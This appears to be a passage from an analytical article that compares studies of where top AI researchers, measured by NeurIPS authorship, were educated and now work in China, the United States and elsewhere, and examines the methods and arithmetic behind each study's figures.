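| What the figure counts | MacroPolo, NeurIPS 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, NeurIPS 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist, NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with first degrees from China | 47% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Authors with first degrees from the US | 18% | – | 13% | 12% |
| Authors working in China | 28% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
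| Authors working in the US | 42% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Chinese-educated authors working in China | – | 57% | 69% | 68% |

Nearly all of the top researchers working in China took their first degree there. If 57 percent of the sample studied in China and 69 percent of those stayed, then about 39 percent of the sample both studied and work there (0.57 × 0.69 = 0.393). According to The Information, 40.6 percent of the sample works in China. The difference is only about 100 people with foreign first degrees, and some of them may be Chinese citizens who went to college abroad. The United States keeps 89 percent of the researchers who studied there. By the same calculation, they make up about 12 percent of the sample, while 34 percent of the sample works in the country. So about two-thirds of the top researchers in America took their first degree in another country.

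The Carnegie Endowment study also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States for 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. In the sample of 10,280, 34.2 percent (about 3,516 people) work in the United States, and 13 percent (about 1,336) have American first degrees. The difference is 2,180, which matches the published gain after allowing for rounding, and China's loss works out the same way. The "gain" is therefore the number of sampled people who work in a country minus the number who went to college there, whenever they moved. Because it includes moves as old as that of a professor who left Beijing in 1998, it can't show whether migration sped up or slowed down in 2025.

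The study's ratio of 30 to 1 also needs care, because it partly reflects the makeup of the sample. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The sample has more than four times as many Chinese-educated people as American-educated ones, so the ratio would be above 4 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to move to the other country. After adjusting for this, the imbalance in how likely people are to move is closer to 7 to 1. That is still large, especially since China has spent two years trying to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and generous grants, as The Straits Times reported in *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

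China's growth has come from keeping its own graduates. Ma and Yang attribute this to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. Ma called that industry "formidable", according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), and pointed to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Both causes are plausible, but records of degrees and employers can't show how much each contributed.

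Elsewhere, South Korea kept 77 percent of its researchers and Europe 60 percent. Peking University replaced Google at the top of the study's ranking of institutions, and the study describes KAIST, in South Korea, as third in "producing" talent. But the ranking must count where people work, since it has included Google, which doesn't award degrees.

### How far the new figures match the old ones

For the same 2022 conference, MacroPolo published workplace shares of 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China, while the Carnegie edition has 46 and 27 percent. Ma and Yang may have switched from counting people by location to counting them by their employer's headquarters, which would raise the American share and slightly lower China's. This is a guess, and corrections to individual records could have had the same effect. Leaving out people with incomplete records fits less well,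 because if those gaps were spread evenly, both shares would have risen, China's to about 31 percent.

The US share fell by 12 points from Carnegie's figure for 2022, but by only 8 from MacroPolo's. On either baseline, China's share rose by about 13 points and overtook the US share.

The two editions also use the word "elite" differently. Ma and Yang apply it to everyone with an accepted paper, the group MacroPolo called "top-tier". MacroPolo used "elite" only for authors who gave oral presentations, 57 percent of whom worked in the United States in 2022. Comparing that 57 percent with Carnegie's 34 percent would wrongly suggest a steep fall in the US share.

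The new sample is large enough that chance hardly matters, but it isn't random. It includes only authors with complete career histories, and the other 60 percent may be different. China leads by 6.4 points among the people Ma and Yang traced. If the United States led by more than about 4 points among everyone else, it would still be ahead overall. MacroPolo looked people up on LinkedIn and personal websites, so its data could include an author with a sparse OpenReview profile.

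There may be a skew toward China, because its AI researchers are younger, and a doctoral student is probably more likely to list a first degree than a professor who earned one thirty years ago. The data firm Digital Science, cited by The Economist, found that 47 percent of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. A random sample is the best check for this skew, and The Economist had one.

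### The Economist's two counts

The Economist published its analysis on March 25, 2026. One part of it counts only the first author of each NeurIPS 2025 paper, usually the person who did most of the work. The count was 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States, or about 37 and 31 percent of the 5,823 accepted papers. The country is where the first author works, according to a footnote to the chart, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). Because the count covers nearly the whole conference, it has almost no sampling error. But it leaves out most of the papers' authors, including the senior researchers who are often listed last, and it doesn't show where anyone came from.

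The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Its results are close to Carnegie's, which makes it unlikely that incomplete profiles created China's lead. Carnegie's four origin and workplace shares are all a little higher than The Economist's. That could happen if The Economist kept people with missing records in its totals, or if researchers from third countries are less likely to have full histories on OpenReview. The two studies' retention rates, 68 and 69 percent, almost match, and both contradict the 11 percent on the relaunched MacroPolo Archive site.

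Carnegie and The Economist disagree about whether Chinese-educated researchers make up a larger share of AI researchers working in the United States than they did in 2022. Carnegie found that the share had risen by 4 percentage points. The Economist puts it at roughly 35 percent, below the 38 percent MacroPolo reported for 2022. The difference is small enough to come from how each study treats missing records, so the direction of change is uncertain.

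The Economist also warned that NeurIPS data may overstate China's strength in AI research. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and China's open-source companies publish more freely than America's secretive labs. To study one of those labs, it examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is far below 35 percent, but the GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, so the two groups aren't comparable.

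AI World used a simpler count and got a similar result to the others. It examined the affiliations on every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs.

### Why most stayed while the American share fell

Sheehan and Zhuang used their follow-up of the 100 Chinese-educated researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 to test whether Chinese researchers leaving the United States could explain a falling American share. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

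That is a loss of a little over 2 percent a year. Because the sample was only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be from about 79 to 92 percent, but even 79 percent would not mean a mass departure. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and 6 were doctoral students or postdocs. Sheehan told KrASIA that America's record was "honestly quite surprising".

The study assigns each institution to the country where it is headquartered, so someone who moved to Shanghai to work for an American company would still be among the 87. Press reports that 87 "were still in the US" therefore slightly overstate the finding.

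Of the 10 who went to China, two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

The follow-up is compatible with a falling American share because the two measures cover different people. NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so most of the 2025 authors must be newcomers to the conference, and the shares depend mainly on where those newcomers work. More of the Chinese newcomers now stay in China. The share of Chinese-educated authors in the United States fell from 56 percent in 2019 to about a third in 2022. If Carnegie's 4-point rise starts from MacroPolo's 38 percent, Chinese-educated researchers in America made up about 14 percent of the 2025 sample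 (0.42 × 0.34), or a quarter of all Chinese-educated authors. Based on The Economist's figures, that last proportion is about 22 percent.

The conference has grown so much that the number of Chinese-educated authors in the United States has almost certainly risen since 2019, even though the country's share of all Chinese-educated authors has fallen.

Return migration has also increased, though the cohort follow-up barely shows it. The Economist found that 28 percent of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. That group includes people who studied outside the United States, and many of its members graduated after 2019. People who had settled in America by 2019 may be less likely to leave than recent graduates, who face stricter visa rules and have better offers at home. A follow-up of the 2022 authors would test this.

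### Measures of moves and of the wider workforce

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. This figure measures recent arrivals, unlike Carnegie's "net gain". Together, the two percentages mean that arrivals were still at about 55 percent of their 2017 level a year earlier and then dropped to 11 percent.

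Such a sudden drop could reflect American visa policy, but part of it may be a delay in the data. The report covers mobility under the heading "AI Authors and Inventors", which suggests that its data come from papers and patents. Someone who moved in 2025 may not publish from a new address until 2026. Later editions will show whether the figure for the last year changes. The figure also doesn't measure how many people left, and the United States can have very few arrivals and still have a large AI workforce, which is the largest in the world according to the same report.

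Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) covers a much broader group than conference authors. It uses online professional profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs to identify about 1.6 million AI workers, many of them software developers. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share of America's AI workforce with Chinese degrees fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent, while the share with Indian degrees rose from 15.6 to 19 percent. Interface also found more AI workers moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in its data.

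The Chinese decline is hard to reconcile with the cohort follow-up. If no Chinese-educated workers had left, America's AI workforce would have had to grow by 38 percent in 17 months to produce the decline. Growth on that scale seems unlikely, because Interface's worldwide total stayed at about 1.6 million. Ordinary engineers may leave more readily than established researchers. But the underlying database also shrank, from 659 million people in the 2024 data to 616 million in September 2025, and anyone who deleted a profile would appear to have left. Interface attributes the decline partly to China's efforts to bring people home, but the profiles alone can't establish that cause.

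Interface's data can't show whether China or the United States leads, because the profiles cover China's domestic workforce so poorly that Interface excluded it. The data are more useful for Europe and India, and for distinguishing kinds of AI work. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) used a language model to sort 1,000 profiles from each of 31 countries into three groups: people with an interest in AI, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers. South Korea had the highest share in the last group, at 27 percent. The model agreed with human judgment on 80 of 100 test profiles. Interface considers the national totals reliable despite errors on individuals, but they are reliable only if the errors cancel out. If the model tends to mistake ordinary developers for AI researchers, every country's total will be too high, and by different amounts.

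### Who leads

The claim that China has overtaken the United States is based on where researchers work. At NeurIPS 2025, China leads among the authors Carnegie traced, in The Economist's sample and in the count of first authors. The gap is bigger in broader counts of researchers. Digital Science finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. China's total is more than that of the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*. Stanford still ranks the United States first, but its count includes developers as well as researchers.

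The United States depends on immigration for its AI researchers much more than China does. If everyone in Carnegie's sample returned to the country of their first degree, the American share of researchers would fall from 34 to 13 percent, and China's would rise from 41 to 57 percent. According to 凤凰网, Ma concluded in The Washington Post that the United States should revoke the proclamation from Donald Trump's first term that restricts Chinese graduate students.

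Both cases are sound. China has more of the people who publish at NeurIPS, but the United States is much better at attracting them from other countries. The Stanford figures and China's rising retention suggest that the United States is becoming less attractive, mostly to people who have not yet moved.

None of these counts shows who has the best people building frontier models, since the leading American labs publish little. Studies of single companies can help but are easy to overread. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart (2026) found that 80 of DeepSeek's authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Those 80 had the strongest research records, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China. This conflicts with Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, which uses DeepSeek to argue that China's frontier AI comes from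 "talent that never left the country".

Johnston and Zegart also found that 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied abroad ended up in China. This is consistent with the 87 percent who stayed at US institutions, because the two studies sampled different groups. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, while the other study started with people already at US institutions. Neither figure shows how likely a typical Chinese researcher abroad is to return to China.
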